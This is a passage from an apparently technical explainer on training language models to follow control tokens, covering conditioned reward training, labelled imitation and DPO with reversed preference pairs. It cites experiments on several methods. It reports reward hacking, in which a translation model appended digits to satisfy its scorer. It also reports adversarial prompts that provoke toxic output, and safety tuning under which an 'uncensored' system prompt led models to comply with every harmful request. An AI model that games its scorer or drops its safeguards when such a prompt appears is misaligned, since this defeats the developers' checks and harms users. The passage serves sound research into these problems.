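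The developer must also decide whether to give the reference model the token. In the example with two answers, if the reference model sees the token and already picks the match 80% of the time, the optimum rises from 88% to 97%. If it misinterprets the token and picks the match only 20% of the time, the optimum falls to 65%. The developer can instead compute the reference probabilities from the question alone, replacing $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, c)$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ in the formula. This removes the effect of any misinterpretation, but also any useful information the reference model has about the token's meaning. The penalty then treats every difference between tokens as drift, even differences that the model showed before training. For a written rule, including the token seems better, since an ordinary model already understands much of the rule. For an invented symbol,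 the two options may work about equally well.

A token can also call for something that the reference model almost never does. In one of Korbak's experiments, a small translation model was trained to write number words as digits, so that "two" became "2" in the French text. It did so in 0.6% of samples before training. With a gap of 2 and $\beta = 1$, the optimum would raise this to only about 4%, and reaching 50% would take a gap of about 5.1. Reinforcement learning with an adaptive KL penalty failed to improve the rate, though the scarcity of rewarded samples may also have contributed to this failure. A different method, whose target assigns zero probability to translations that break the rule, reached 70%. The task had one fixed rule and no control token, but the same arithmetic applies to any token whose matching answers start out this rare.

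The objective also does not constrain the policy on prompts outside the training distribution, because it averages only over the pairs $(c,x)$ that occur in training. Two policies that agree on those pairs get the same value, even if one answers sensibly when the token is missing and the other answers as if it were still there. Ordinary RLHF has unseen prompts too, but its developers usually want the same preference to apply to them. An unseen token stands for a different preference, so developers cannot default to one used in training.

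Developers can specify how the model should behave when a prompt has no preference token by including such prompts in training. If every answer to such a prompt gets the same score, the optimal behaviour is the reference model's. If developers want a different default, they need a score for how well an answer matches it. If training includes no prompts of this kind, the behaviour depends on how the network generalises, and developers can only discover it by testing the model without the token.

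### Is this only instruction following?

A sceptic could accept the whole argument and still conclude that calling the request a control token adds only a name, and perhaps some notation, to ordinary RLHF. Labellers in ordinary RLHF already prefer brief answers when the prompt includes "Answer briefly", so their reward is conditioned on the request without a special objective.

Mathematically, conditioned training has the same optimum as standard reward-based fine-tuning, and it needs no new algorithm as long as each answer is scored individually. When the preference is a written rule in the system prompt, it is hard to distinguish a control token from an instruction.

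The objective doesn't determine how much control a model learns. In ordinary instruction data, "answer briefly" may appear mostly with questions that deserve a brief answer anyway, so a model can do well while ignoring the instruction. Conditioned training deliberately provides contrast by scoring the same answer differently under different tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o mini's score fell when they simply wrote the rule into its prompt, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't always provide enough of this contrast, at least in a small model from 2024.

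Some tokens also have no prior meaning. He and colleagues put a marker before each weight to show which reward it refers to. Ordinary text doesn't explain how a weight of 0.3 after such a marker should change an answer, so the model can learn this only from the training signal. In contrast, the reference model has already partly learned what a plain-language instruction means, and training strengthens or corrects that meaning. The sceptic can still call both instruction following, but they start from very different reference models, and the formula for $\pi^*$ shows how much the reference model affects the result.

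### Faults that carry over

Because the objective is the standard one, it has the same faults as other reward-based training. The best known is that training exploits errors in the scorer. If the scorer overrates an answer by 2 points, the optimum multiplies that answer's weight by $e^{2/\beta}$, which is 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and about 485 million at $\beta = 0.1$.

For example, the scorer in Korbak's translation task gave 1 if the translation contained a digit for every number word in the source, and 0 otherwise. A model trained with REINFORCE and no KL penalty learned to append all the digits to the end of each translation. Its translations met the scorer's criterion, but their overlap with human translations collapsed.

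Control tokens make another version of this possible. Suppose a second token means that numbers should be written as words, and its scorer only checks that the words are present. A translation followed by both the digits and the words would get full marks under either token. A policy that ignores the token could then earn the maximum reward even with perfectly balanced data, and the match score would not show that control was missing. Developers can check for this by also scoring each answer under the other token. If the score doesn't drop, either the two preferences are compatible or the scorer is too easy to satisfy.

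Human judgement can also be at fault. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation work, labellers preferred the trained model's mostly copied sentences to human-written reference summaries 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The researchers concluded that the labellers' standard differed from the one the researchers had meant to teach. A control token cannot correct this, because "Helpfulness 5" means whatever the raters gave a 5. If raters disagree about helpfulness, their views are still averaged within that token.

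Wang and colleagues describe how Anthropic researchers tested for over-optimisation. The researchers split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained policies against one model and evaluated them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training but diverged at high reward, because the first model scored the policy too highly. Larger reward models were more robust. In conditioned training, this comparison is worth making separately for each token, because a scorer can be reliable for common requests but poor for rare ones, and an average over all tokens would mostly reflect the common ones.

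## Training on labelled examples without an explicit penalty

Developers can teach a model to follow control tokens using the loss of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which contains no reward and no penalty. This is labelled imitation, and it has four steps:

1. Collect questions with answers of mixed quality, and have people, a classifier or a reward model score each answer.
2. Turn each score into a token, such as "good" above some threshold and "bad" below it, or simply write the score as a number.
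3. Put the token in the prompt and train the model to reproduce the answer that received it.
4. When the model is in use, put the desired token in the prompt.

The loss is the one for supervised fine-tuning with a token $c$ added to the prompt:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,c)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big]$$

In each training example, the developer derives the label from the answer itself, and the loss includes no comparison between that answer and a better one.

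### The implicit reward

Suppose two answers to a question, A and B, are equally common in the data. A judge calls A good with probability 0.9 and B good with probability 0.3. In 1,000 examples, A appears 450 times with the good token and 50 times with the bad one, while B appears 150 times with the good token and 350 times with the bad one. A model that fits these data perfectly produces A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time when given the good token. When given the bad token, it produces A 12.5% of the time and B 87.5% of the time.

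Bayes' rule gives the general result:

$$\pi(y\mid x,c) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\;p(c\mid x,y)}{p(c\mid x)}$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the answer's share of the data and $p(c \mid x,y)$ is the probability that it receives the token $c$. The best policy in reward-based fine-tuning was the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by a constant. The two formulas coincide if the reference model is the distribution of answers in the data, $\beta$ is 1, and the reward is

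$$r(x,c,y) = \log p(c\mid x,y)$$

In the example, A's reward under the good token is $\ln 0.9$, or −0.11, and B's is $\ln 0.3$, or −1.20. The gap of 1.10 makes A three times as likely as B.

This reward is zero when an answer is certain to receive the token, and it falls without limit as the token becomes less likely. The optimum therefore penalises mismatches, even though the loss contains no explicit penalty. Under the good token, training raises A's probability more often than B's, and B's probability falls because the probabilities must sum to one.

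An accurate label can have a stronger effect than a modest reward. In Korbak's translation task, a reward gap of 2 would raise the share of translations with digits from 0.6% to only about 4%. A token that marked exactly those translations would raise the share to 100% at the optimum, because every other translation would have an implicit reward of minus infinity. But 10,000 samples would contain only about 60 translations with digits to learn from.

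Labelled imitation has no $\beta$ that the developer can lower to strengthen the preference when labels are less clear-cut. In the example with A and B, a $\beta$ of 0.5 would square the two label probabilities and raise A's share under the good token from 75% to 90%. Without that setting, a developer who wants a sharper preference has to change the labels, for instance by raising the threshold.

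The model also learns to use the token only if doing so lowers its loss. In the example, its average loss is 1 bit per answer if it ignores the token, because the two answers are equally likely. Using the token lowers the loss to 0.70 bits. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, derive this gap for a related pretraining method. It equals the information the token gives about the text beyond what the context gives. If all the answers to a question carry the same label, the gap is zero, and the model learns nothing about the token from that question.

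### Why the bad examples stay

A developer who wants only good answers could delete the bad ones. In the example, that would leave 450 copies of A and 150 of B, and plain supervised fine-tuning on them would again give A a probability of 75% and B 25%. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the bad examples therefore do not affect the model's behaviour under the good token.

Real data are limited, and a bad answer can still teach a model grammar, facts or programming syntax. Marking bad answers with a separate token lets the model learn these things without making the bad answers likely when the prompt contains the good token. If users will ever request a lower level, the bad examples are also the only ones that teach the model to produce it.

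In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of discarding all but the best examples. To make GPT-2 less toxic, they scored its continuations with a toxicity classifier, sorted them into five equal groups and gave each group its own token. Training on only the best group gave an average worst-case toxicity score of 0.115, compared with 0.194 for training on all five. However, the text deteriorated. Its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another language model, rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and its variety of three-word sequences fell by a fifth. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the small set of best examples.

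### Korbak and colleagues' comparison

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared labelled imitation, which they call conditional training, with four other ways of using the same scores. Most of their work concerns pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, with three separate goals: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the PEP 8 style guide. The objectives differ in how they treat a bad sentence or line of code:

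| Objective | Treatment of bad text |
|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | Imitate it |
| Filtering | Delete the document if its average score is too low |
| Conditional training | Imitate it under the bad token |
| Unlikelihood training | Lower the probability of each of its tokens |
| Reward-weighted regression | Imitate it with a smaller weight |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Imitate it with a weight that depends on how its score compares with the expected score |

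"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" tests conditional training by putting a good or bad token before every sentence or line, which worked substantially better than one token per document. For toxicity, a sentence received the good token only if a classifier scored it at 0.00056 or lower, as it did for about 5% of sentences. For personal information, a single detected item was enough for the bad token, and for code, a single style violation was enough.

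The threshold affects what text each token stands for. By Bayes' rule, a token $c$ can make a text at most $1/p(c)$ times as likely as it is in the data, where $p(c)$ is the fraction of the data labelled with that token. A good token on 5% of sentences can therefore make a sentence up to 20 times as likely, while a bad token on the other 95% can raise a sentence's probability by only about 5%. The bad token in the toxicity task therefore stood for something close to ordinary web text.

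Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences without a control token. This slightly improved the model's general ability, probably because text without control tokens would otherwise have been unfamiliar to it.

With the good token, the model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after standard pretraining. Conditional training was the only method that, in all three tasks, no other method beat on both unwanted behaviour and general ability, measured as closeness to the output of a much larger model (GPT-3 or its programming counterpart). Filtering also performed well and produced the fewest style violations in code, but it reduced ability the most in two of the tasks. The two weighted methods reduced unwanted text only slightly. For toxicity, the weight in reward-weighted regression fell from 1 for a harmless sentence to 0.37 for a certainly toxic one, so the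 model still imitated toxic sentences quite strongly.

Unlikelihood training is the one method in the comparison with an explicit penalty. It maximises

$$\sum_{\text{good}} \log \pi_\theta(\text{segment}) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{\text{bad}}\sum_j \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(\text{token}_j)\big)$$

where a segment is a sentence or line, each probability is conditional on the preceding text, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model gives a token in a bad segment a probability of 0.9, that token contributes $\ln 0.1$, or −2.3. At a probability of 0.1, it contributes only −0.1.

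Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that would provoke toxic text, and after ten rounds the model trained with the unlikelihood penalty was the most robust by a wide margin. This robustness came with very low accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. One likely reason is that the penalty applies to every token in a bad sentence, including harmless words that the model should still predict. When the prompts were meant to draw out personal information, the unlikelihood model was the least robust. In ordinary samples, the penalty reduced leaks and style violations only slightly.

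Conditional training gave more even results. Under attack, it beat standard pretraining by up to a factor of ten on both toxicity and personal information, and it did slightly better at last-word prediction. On programming problems, it did no better than filtering or the weighted methods. However, the attacks were still becoming more effective after ten rounds.

An explicit penalty seems better suited to a fault that lies in particular words. Lu and colleagues used one, unlikelihood training, against repetition, where the repeated words are themselves the problem. Human raters gave unlikelihood training an overall score of 3.00, Quark 2.77, and the two combined 3.87, so the penalty and Quark's tokens helped in different ways.

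### The same objectives in fine-tuning

Korbak and colleagues also tested using the scores only later in training. They pretrained models in the standard way on the first half or nine-tenths of the data, then used the scores for the rest. For personal information, the rate of unwanted text was 0.0013 when conditional training was used throughout, 0.0018 when it was used for the last 1.6 billion tokens, and 0.0023 when it was used for roughly the last 300 million. The model trained with scores throughout was as bad after ten rounds of attack as a fine-tuned one was after a single round.

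This comparison favours early training, but the early model also saw more scored text. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. Adding new tokens to a finished model also lowered its performance for about the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, a third of the shorter run. Even that run used about a tenth of the total training data, far more than developers usually use for fine-tuning. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a brief fine-tuning run would work on a large modern model.

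The main evaluations used only the control token for good text. They show that labels can improve a model's output, but they don't test how well the model responds to the other tokens.

### Scores, ranks and several qualities

SteerLM replaces the two tokens with predicted scores on several attributes. In *HelpSteer*, a predictor with 13 billion parameters gives nine labels, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Unlike a single "good" token, these labels can describe an answer that is helpful but verbose.

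*HelpSteer2* (2024) argues that the original method doesn't explicitly enforce the requested attributes. Its alternative, SteerLM 2.0, applies Bayes' rule directly, as in the formula above, using a reward model's estimates of how likely each answer is to have those attributes to define the best distribution over answers. The trained SteerLM model then writes several answers to each prompt, and a KL loss trains it to match that distribution. The original method would already have reached such a distribution with a perfect fit, so the extra stage corrects for imperfect learning.

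*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) uses a written comment from GPT-3.5 Turbo as the token instead of a score. The resulting dialogue model stayed close to its supervised starting point, with a perplexity similar to that of a DPO model. The paper's version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting point and had a very large perplexity. That version scored and collected answers differently from the original, so the result may not apply to SteerLM generally.

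In a more recent test, Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on conversations that expressed a requested concept. One version received the request as a written instruction, and another received a SteerLM-style list of features with levels. The written instruction produced stronger control, but neither version was consistently better at resisting prompts designed to remove the concept. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke 21 of the 47 concepts that the instruction version could express and 11 of the 33 that the list version could express, but another automated search for such prompts did more damage to the list version. Both versions lost more of their control than a model whose pretraining included a separate channel for control signals.

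The instruction probably has an advantage because the model had already learned what its words meant. Translating a concept into a fixed list of features can lose part of its meaning, which may also explain some of the difference.

Quark adds repeated sampling. After each round of training, the model writes new answers conditioned on the best token, and the algorithm adds them to the pool and sorts the whole pool again. If the answers to each prompt are spread evenly over five tokens, a single round can make an answer at most five times as likely as it is in the data. Later rounds can go further because the new samples shift the data.

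Most of Quark's benefit seems to depend on drawing new samples from the model as it is trained. The original GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52% of prompts. PPO reduced this to 4.4% and Quark to 3.5%. In a separate validation test, the rate was also 3.5% with the full method, but 18.3% when all new samples came from the original model. Lu and colleagues classify Quark as reinforcement learning, although its loss consists only of an imitation term and a KL penalty.

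Quark's tokens are ranks, however, so the level each one stands for can change during training. Toxicity fell under all five tokens as training went on, while their order stayed the same. The middle token stands for text that is average for the current pool, which keeps improving. A developer who needs the same level of a quality every time should use the score itself.

Rewards-in-Context also trains a model to imitate labelled examples, with several measured rewards as the labels in the prompt. Yang and colleagues report that it took about 10% of the computing time of reinforcement learning with several objectives.

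Guo and colleagues use labelled imitation as the first stage of Controllable Preference Optimization, before a second stage with preference pairs. They compared it with plain supervised fine-tuning on their data, and GPT-4 rated both models out of 10:

| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain supervised | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 | 5.77 |
| With tokens | 6.43 | 8.50 | 5.18 | 6.70 |

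Nearly all of the gain is in harmlessness, and helpfulness is slightly lower. Harmlessness may improve partly because the data include harmful answers, and plain fine-tuning lacks the tokens that distinguish them from harmless ones. The evaluation prompts for the model trained with tokens also included the token for the quality being tested, which was Harmlessness 5 on prompts designed to get round its safeguards. The plain model had no such token, so the comparison shows the combined benefit of training with tokens and requesting the quality in the prompt. When Guo and colleagues varied the requested level, the model with tokens also followed it better than the plain one.

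### Limits of imitation

A model can learn to meet a requested score only from examples with that score or a similar one. Nine attributes with five levels each make 1,953,125 combinations. Training in *HelpSteer* ran for 800 steps of 128 examples each, or about 100,000 examples, many of them repeats, so most combinations never appeared. The model may interpolate sensibly between those that did, but the loss doesn't measure whether it does. If a prompt requests the top score on a question that nobody answered well, the model may copy the length and confident tone of top answers to easier questions without their accuracy.

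Noisy labels do the most damage when the desired behaviour is rare. In the earlier example, translations with digits make up 0.6% of samples. If the labeller also gives the good token to 1% of the others by mistake, then in 10,000 samples the token marks 60 correct examples and about 99 wrong ones. The model would follow the request only 38% of the time, although the labeller was right about 99% of all samples. A developer who looks only at the labeller's overall accuracy could easily miss this problem. Reinforcement learning with the same labeller would also reward those mistakes.

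Some answers also score well by luck. Suppose the data come from multiple-choice questions with four options, and the scorer checks only the final choice. One answer in ten comes from careful work and is right 90% of the time, and the rest are guesses, which are right 25% of the time. In 1,000 answers, the scorer then gives the token "correct" to 90 careful answers and 225 lucky guesses. A model trained on this data will guess 71% of the time when the prompt requests a correct answer. It will be right on about 44% of new questions, which is better than the 32% in the data but far below the 90% for careful work.

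Reinforcement learning can do better here because it compares average results over many attempts, which are 0.9 for careful work and 0.25 for guessing. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would work carefully 99% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, it would do so only 18% of the time, less often than the imitating model, so the benefit depends on a small $\beta$. A developer who prefers imitation can reduce the effect of luck by scoring the reasoning as well as the final choice.

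## Preference pairs whose ranking depends on the control token

Labelled imitation never compares two answers to the same question. DPO does, and developers can make its comparisons depend on the control token $c$ by adding the token to the prompt wherever the loss uses a probability:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,c,y_w) - s_\theta(x,c,y_l)\big)\big]$$

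$$s_\theta(x,c,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)\big]$$

Guo and colleagues use this loss in the second stage of Controllable Preference Optimization. There, the preferred answer $y_w$ is the one that better fits the control token, even if most people would call it worse.

The gap between the two implicit rewards is the margin, $m$. Each training step changes the parameters in the direction

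$$-\nabla_\theta L = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,c) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,c)\big)\big]$$

The first gradient raises the probability of the matching answer under that token, and the second lowers the probability of the mismatching one. Both are scaled by $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.88 at a margin of −2, and 0.12 at a margin of 2. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order therefore get larger updates.

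Both answers in a pair need the same control token, because the normalising constant in DPO is now $Z(x,c)$ and might not cancel if the tokens differ. The loss therefore can't directly compare one answer under two tokens, and a developer who wants to teach that contrast has to write two pairs, one for each token.

### The reversed pair

Suppose a question has a short answer and a long one. The training data include this pair twice, once with the token "short" in the prompt and the short answer preferred, and once with the token "long" and the long answer preferred. The two examples don't contradict each other, because each ranking applies only to its own prompt.

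| Policy | Loss under "short" | Loss under "long" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the token, margin 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Ignores the token, favours the short answer by 2 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 2.254 |
| Follows the token, margin 2 each time | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.254 |

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every margin is 0 and the sum is $2\ln 2$, or 1.386. A policy that ignores the control token can't get below this. Raising its margin on one pair above 0 lowers its margin on the other below 0 by the same amount, and the second pair's loss rises by more than the first pair's falls. If the data contained only the "short" pair, the policy could reach 0.127 on it by favouring short answers everywhere.

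The floor of 1.386 assumes that the reference model gives the two answers the same odds under both tokens. If the reference model already follows the tokens, a policy that ignores them has a loss above 1.386. If the reference model instead does the opposite of what the tokens indicate, a policy that ignores them can get below 1.386 just by not repeating that error.

At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 changes the odds between the two answers by a factor of 485 million, but the change per token is small. If each answer has 200 tokens, the model can reach this margin by making each token of the matching answer about 5% more likely and each token of the other about 5% less likely.

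### Two opposed system prompts

*Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Gallego, 2024) tests preference pairs whose ranking reverses when the system prompt changes. A model answers a risky question, criticises its own answer and rewrites it into a harmless one. The rewrite is preferred when the system prompt describes a helpful yet harmless assistant, and the original is preferred when the prompt is "You are an uncensored AI assistant". The reversed pairs need no new answers or labels.

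The baseline was ordinary DPO on the same answers, always with the safe prompt. Gallego then gave each model adversarial requests under both prompts, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer fitted the prompt in force. The scores are the share that did:

| Model | Training | Safe prompt | Uncensored prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, 7B | None added | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| | Ordinary DPO | 0.96 | 0.12 |
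| | Reversed pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SOLAR, 10.7B | None added | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| | Ordinary DPO | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | Reversed pairs | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Ordinary DPO never saw the uncensored prompt, yet it changed behaviour under that prompt more than under the safe one. Nothing in its loss confined the new preference to the prompt that came with it. (A score of 1.00 in the last column also means that the model went along with every harmful request in the test, so this is a success that many developers would not want to ship.)

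In a second experiment, Gallego added pairs that contrast an honest assistant with a role-played persona. OpenHermes then averaged 0.98 over four system prompts when trained on reversed pairs and 0.74 when trained with ordinary DPO. The SOLAR model with no added training scored 0.65 under the uncensored prompt in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little, but the gap between 0.12 and 1.00 is much too wide to be explained by this variation.

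It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the reversal. The baseline lacked the uncensored prompt, and Gallego did not test supervised fine-tuning on the same answers under both prompts, which might have closed part of the gap. The test also used only the two prompts from training and no intermediate ones. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (2025) extends the design to intermediate levels. A teacher model receives a rubric, such as one for formality or creativity, and writes answers that should earn different scores on it. Any two scores then give two training examples.

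### Pairs for a five-point scale

With numerical tokens, the ranking of a pair can change at any point along the scale. Guo and colleagues start with instructions that each have four answers from different models, rated on each quality. They attach either a single token or a combination of tokens to the instruction, keeping a balanced mix of the two. They then score all four answers by their distance from the request and use the scores to form preference pairs. After the labelled-imitation stage, they train the model on the resulting 120,000 pairs for three epochs.

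GPT-4 then rated the helpfulness of the answers out of 10 as the requested level rose:

| Training | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled imitation | 4.48 | 5.55 | 6.11 | 6.50 | 6.63 |
| Then ordinary DPO | 6.46 | 6.53 | 6.51 | 6.81 | 6.83 |
| Then conditioned pairs | 1.29 | 2.12 | 5.33 | 6.87 | 6.92 |

Ordinary DPO removed most of the control learned from imitation, presumably because its pairs favoured the better answer regardless of the token. Conditioned pairs widened the range from 2.15 points to 5.63. Nearly all of the difference between the two methods is at the bottom of the scale. At level 5 they score almost the same, at 6.92 and 6.83 for helpfulness and 8.80 and 8.78 for honesty, so a developer who only requests level 5 gains little on these two qualities from conditioned pairs. Harmlessness has only two levels. With the harmless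 token, conditioned pairs scored 7.64 and ordinary DPO scored 7.20. With the harmful token, conditioned pairs scored 1.56 and ordinary DPO scored 7.50.

The steps are also uneven. Helpfulness jumps by more than 3 points between levels 2 and 3 and hardly moves between 4 and 5, and honesty falls from 6.86 to 6.32 between levels 2 and 3. One possible reason is the way distance scores rank pairs. If two answers have measured scores $a > b$, the higher one wins whenever

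$$c > \frac{a+b}{2}$$

A pair scoring 5 and 2 therefore changes its ranking at a requested score of 3.5, so requests for 4 and 5 both favour the better answer. Among pairs of whole-number scores, only a 5 against a 4 reverses between those two tokens. If the data contain few such pairs, the loss does little to train the model to treat the two tokens differently. But the near tie at the top may have a simpler explanation, which is that a model with 7 billion parameters can't produce better answers.

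When the requested rating is midway between the two answers' ratings, the answers tie, as answers rated 5 and 1 do for a request of 3. DPO has no label for a tie. If the developer picks the winner by tossing a coin, each answer wins about half the time, so the best margin is 0 and the pairs add only noise. Leaving them out is simpler. If the match score also counts qualities the prompt doesn't specify, such as honesty, those qualities break the tie, and a pair meant to train helpfulness trains honesty instead.

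The weight on control, $\lambda$, can decide which answer wins even without a tie. If $\lambda$ is high, an answer at the requested level of helpfulness can beat a more honest one. This is one way too much weight on control can reduce quality, as it did in Guo and colleagues' sensitivity test. They explain the drop more generally, saying that excessive control affects the model's capacity to generate.

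### Both scores as goals

*Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also uses reversed pairs, but its goal is a model that gives only the best answers. It includes the lower levels to improve training.

If a judge scores two answers 9 and 8, ordinary DPO trained on this pair alone has its optimum where the first answer has a probability of 1 and the second 0, even though the second is nearly as good. Zhang, Liu and colleagues turn the pair into two. The first answer is preferred when the prompt specifies a target score of 9, and the second is preferred when the target is 8. Answers are ranked by the negative squared difference between their score and the target, so the preferred answer gets 0 and the other gets −1 in both cases. This turns a dataset of $N$ pairs into one of $2N$ without new answers or ratings. When the trained model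 is used, the prompt always specifies the maximum score, 10.

Putting goal scores in the prompt also separates high-scoring winners from low-scoring ones. Suppose an answer scored 9 beats an answer scored 0 in one pair, and an answer scored 1 beats the same 0 in another. Ordinary DPO doesn't determine how the model should split probability between the 9 and the 1. With the scores in the prompt, these two answers win under different control tokens.

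The next table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent and corrects for length:

| Model | No added training | Ordinary DPO | Both scores as goals | Same, half the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20.9% | 21.5% | 31.2% | 29.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 49.2% | 50.7% | 59.3% | 53.1% |

Relabelling half of the prompts gives as many pairs as the original dataset, so the gain doesn't come only from having more pairs. The effect on academic tests was smaller and less consistent. Qwen's average rose from 53.7 with ordinary DPO to 54.5, while a Mistral model's fell from 50.3 to 50.1.

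A further test shows how much the reversed pairs add. When a Llama model was trained on its own answers, scored by a small judge of 0.4 billion parameters, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 41.8%. Putting only the preferred answer's score in the prompt, with no reversed pairs, raised it to 44.7%, and adding the reversed pairs raised it to 48.2%. With a much stronger judge, the same method without reversed pairs reached 48.7%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues take this to mean that reversal helps most when the judge is noisy, because some rejected answers are then good.

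These results are weak evidence of control because every reported model was asked for the highest level. They don't show whether asking for a 6 would produce a 6.

### Answers judged against written rules

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, who wrote the rules for the publisher and the game studio, build their preference pairs by counting errors. The rules in their training data are simpler than those two. Each rule states which of eight risk categories, such as violence and privacy violation, it allows. Ten handwritten templates turn the 256 possible combinations into 2,560 rules.

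A classifier based on GPT-4 identified the risks in each of about 39,700 questions. Four rules were then drawn for each question. The first allows no risks, the second allows some of the question's risks, and the third allows all of them plus others. The fourth leaves out at least one of the question's risks and allows at least one that the question doesn't have. Because every question appears with both permissive and restrictive rules, the model can't infer the rule from the question's subject.

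Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues generated the answers with GPT-4o and a copy of it that they had fine-tuned to refuse much less. They prompted both models with various rules to get a mix of careful and risky answers. Language-model judges then recorded which risks each answer contained and whether it addressed the question. These records determine the error score, which a refusal raises more than an allowed risk does but less than a disallowed one. The preferred answer in a pair must contain no disallowed risk, and the rejected one can be any answer with a higher error score. The final dataset has 122,000 pairs.

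Under these scores, changing the rule reverses some rankings but not others. A request for a duel scene might get three answers: a bloody scene, a scene without violent detail, and a refusal. The bloody scene ranks above the refusal if the rule allows violence and below it otherwise. The scene without violent detail has no errors under either rule, so it ranks above the bloody one in both cases. The pairs therefore teach the model to include risky content the rule allows rather than refuse, but they do little to help a game studio that wants gore because it suits the game.

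Training began with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and continued with DPO on the pairs. After the supervised stage alone, 47.5% of a Llama 3.1 8B model's answers were helpful and within the rule, and 17.2% were helpful but broke it. DPO raised the first share to 52.0% and cut the second to 5.2%, and the combined score for helpfulness and safety rose from 0.238 to 0.408. These figures are for kinds of risk that the training data covered. The model probably broke the rule more often after the supervised stage because that stage never shows it an answer marked as a violation.

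### Pairs that differ in more than one way

A model trained on a preference pair learns from every difference between the two answers, including those the developer never considered. If harmless rewrites tend to be shorter than the originals, the model can learn that the safe prompt means "be brief". Reversing the ranking when the token changes removes a general preference for short answers, because each length wins once, but the preferred answer's length and safety still change together. To separate them, the data would need some pairs in which the harmless answer is longer. *Icon²* (2025) advises against generating a pair's two answers from opposite system prompts, because it says this invites reward hacking and lacks fine-grained control.

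Instructions with several constraints have a related problem. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) describes a prompt with six constraints, A to F. One answer meets A, B, C and D, and the other meets D, E and F. If the first is preferred, the model may learn that E and F are undesirable. The paper proposes rewriting E and F in the prompt as their opposites. The first answer then meets all six constraints, and the second is no better on any of them.

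Pairing only the most extreme answers is also risky. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that the usual method of pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest-scoring one stopped improving models as the number of samples grew. Numerical tokens are another reason for caution, because under the midpoint rule the ranking of such a pair changes only near the middle of the scale.

*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) writes new prompts to fit existing answers. The method starts with near misses, such as a good answer in three bullet points when the user requested two. The model corrects its answer using a hint from a stronger model, and the correction ranks above the original under the user's prompt. The stronger model then writes a second prompt that the original answer satisfies, which reverses the ranking. Answers with factual errors, unsafe content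 or missing parts never get a second prompt. Only 282 of the 2,428 near misses led to a reversed pair, and these were added to 1,443 ordinary pairs.

For 146 held-out cases, Wang, Lu and colleagues checked how the implicit rewards ranked the two answers:

| Training pairs | Correct under the original prompt | Correct under the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary, with 282 duplicated | 99.3% | 6.8% |
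| With 282 mechanically reversed constraints | 95.9% | 32.9% |
| With 282 fitted prompts | 100% | 62.3% |

An implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so 6.8% is much worse than having learned nothing. Training on ordinary pairs had moved the model against the fitting answer in more than nine cases out of ten, under prompts that were not in its data. As with Gallego's baseline, training had made an answer less likely in general when the label applied only to one prompt. Fitted prompts mostly fixed this. The average per-token margin under the second prompt rose from −0.349 to 0.011, which is close to no preference. Human annotators who read the second prompts without knowing the labels agreed with the reversed ranking 99% of the time, so bad labels are probably not the reason for the small margin.

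The proportion of reversed pairs also matters. Wang, Lu and colleagues' model averaged 34.4 on IFBench, a test of instruction following, when trained with none, 35.5 with roughly one for every five ordinary pairs, and 32.8 with three for every ten.

### When both answers become less likely

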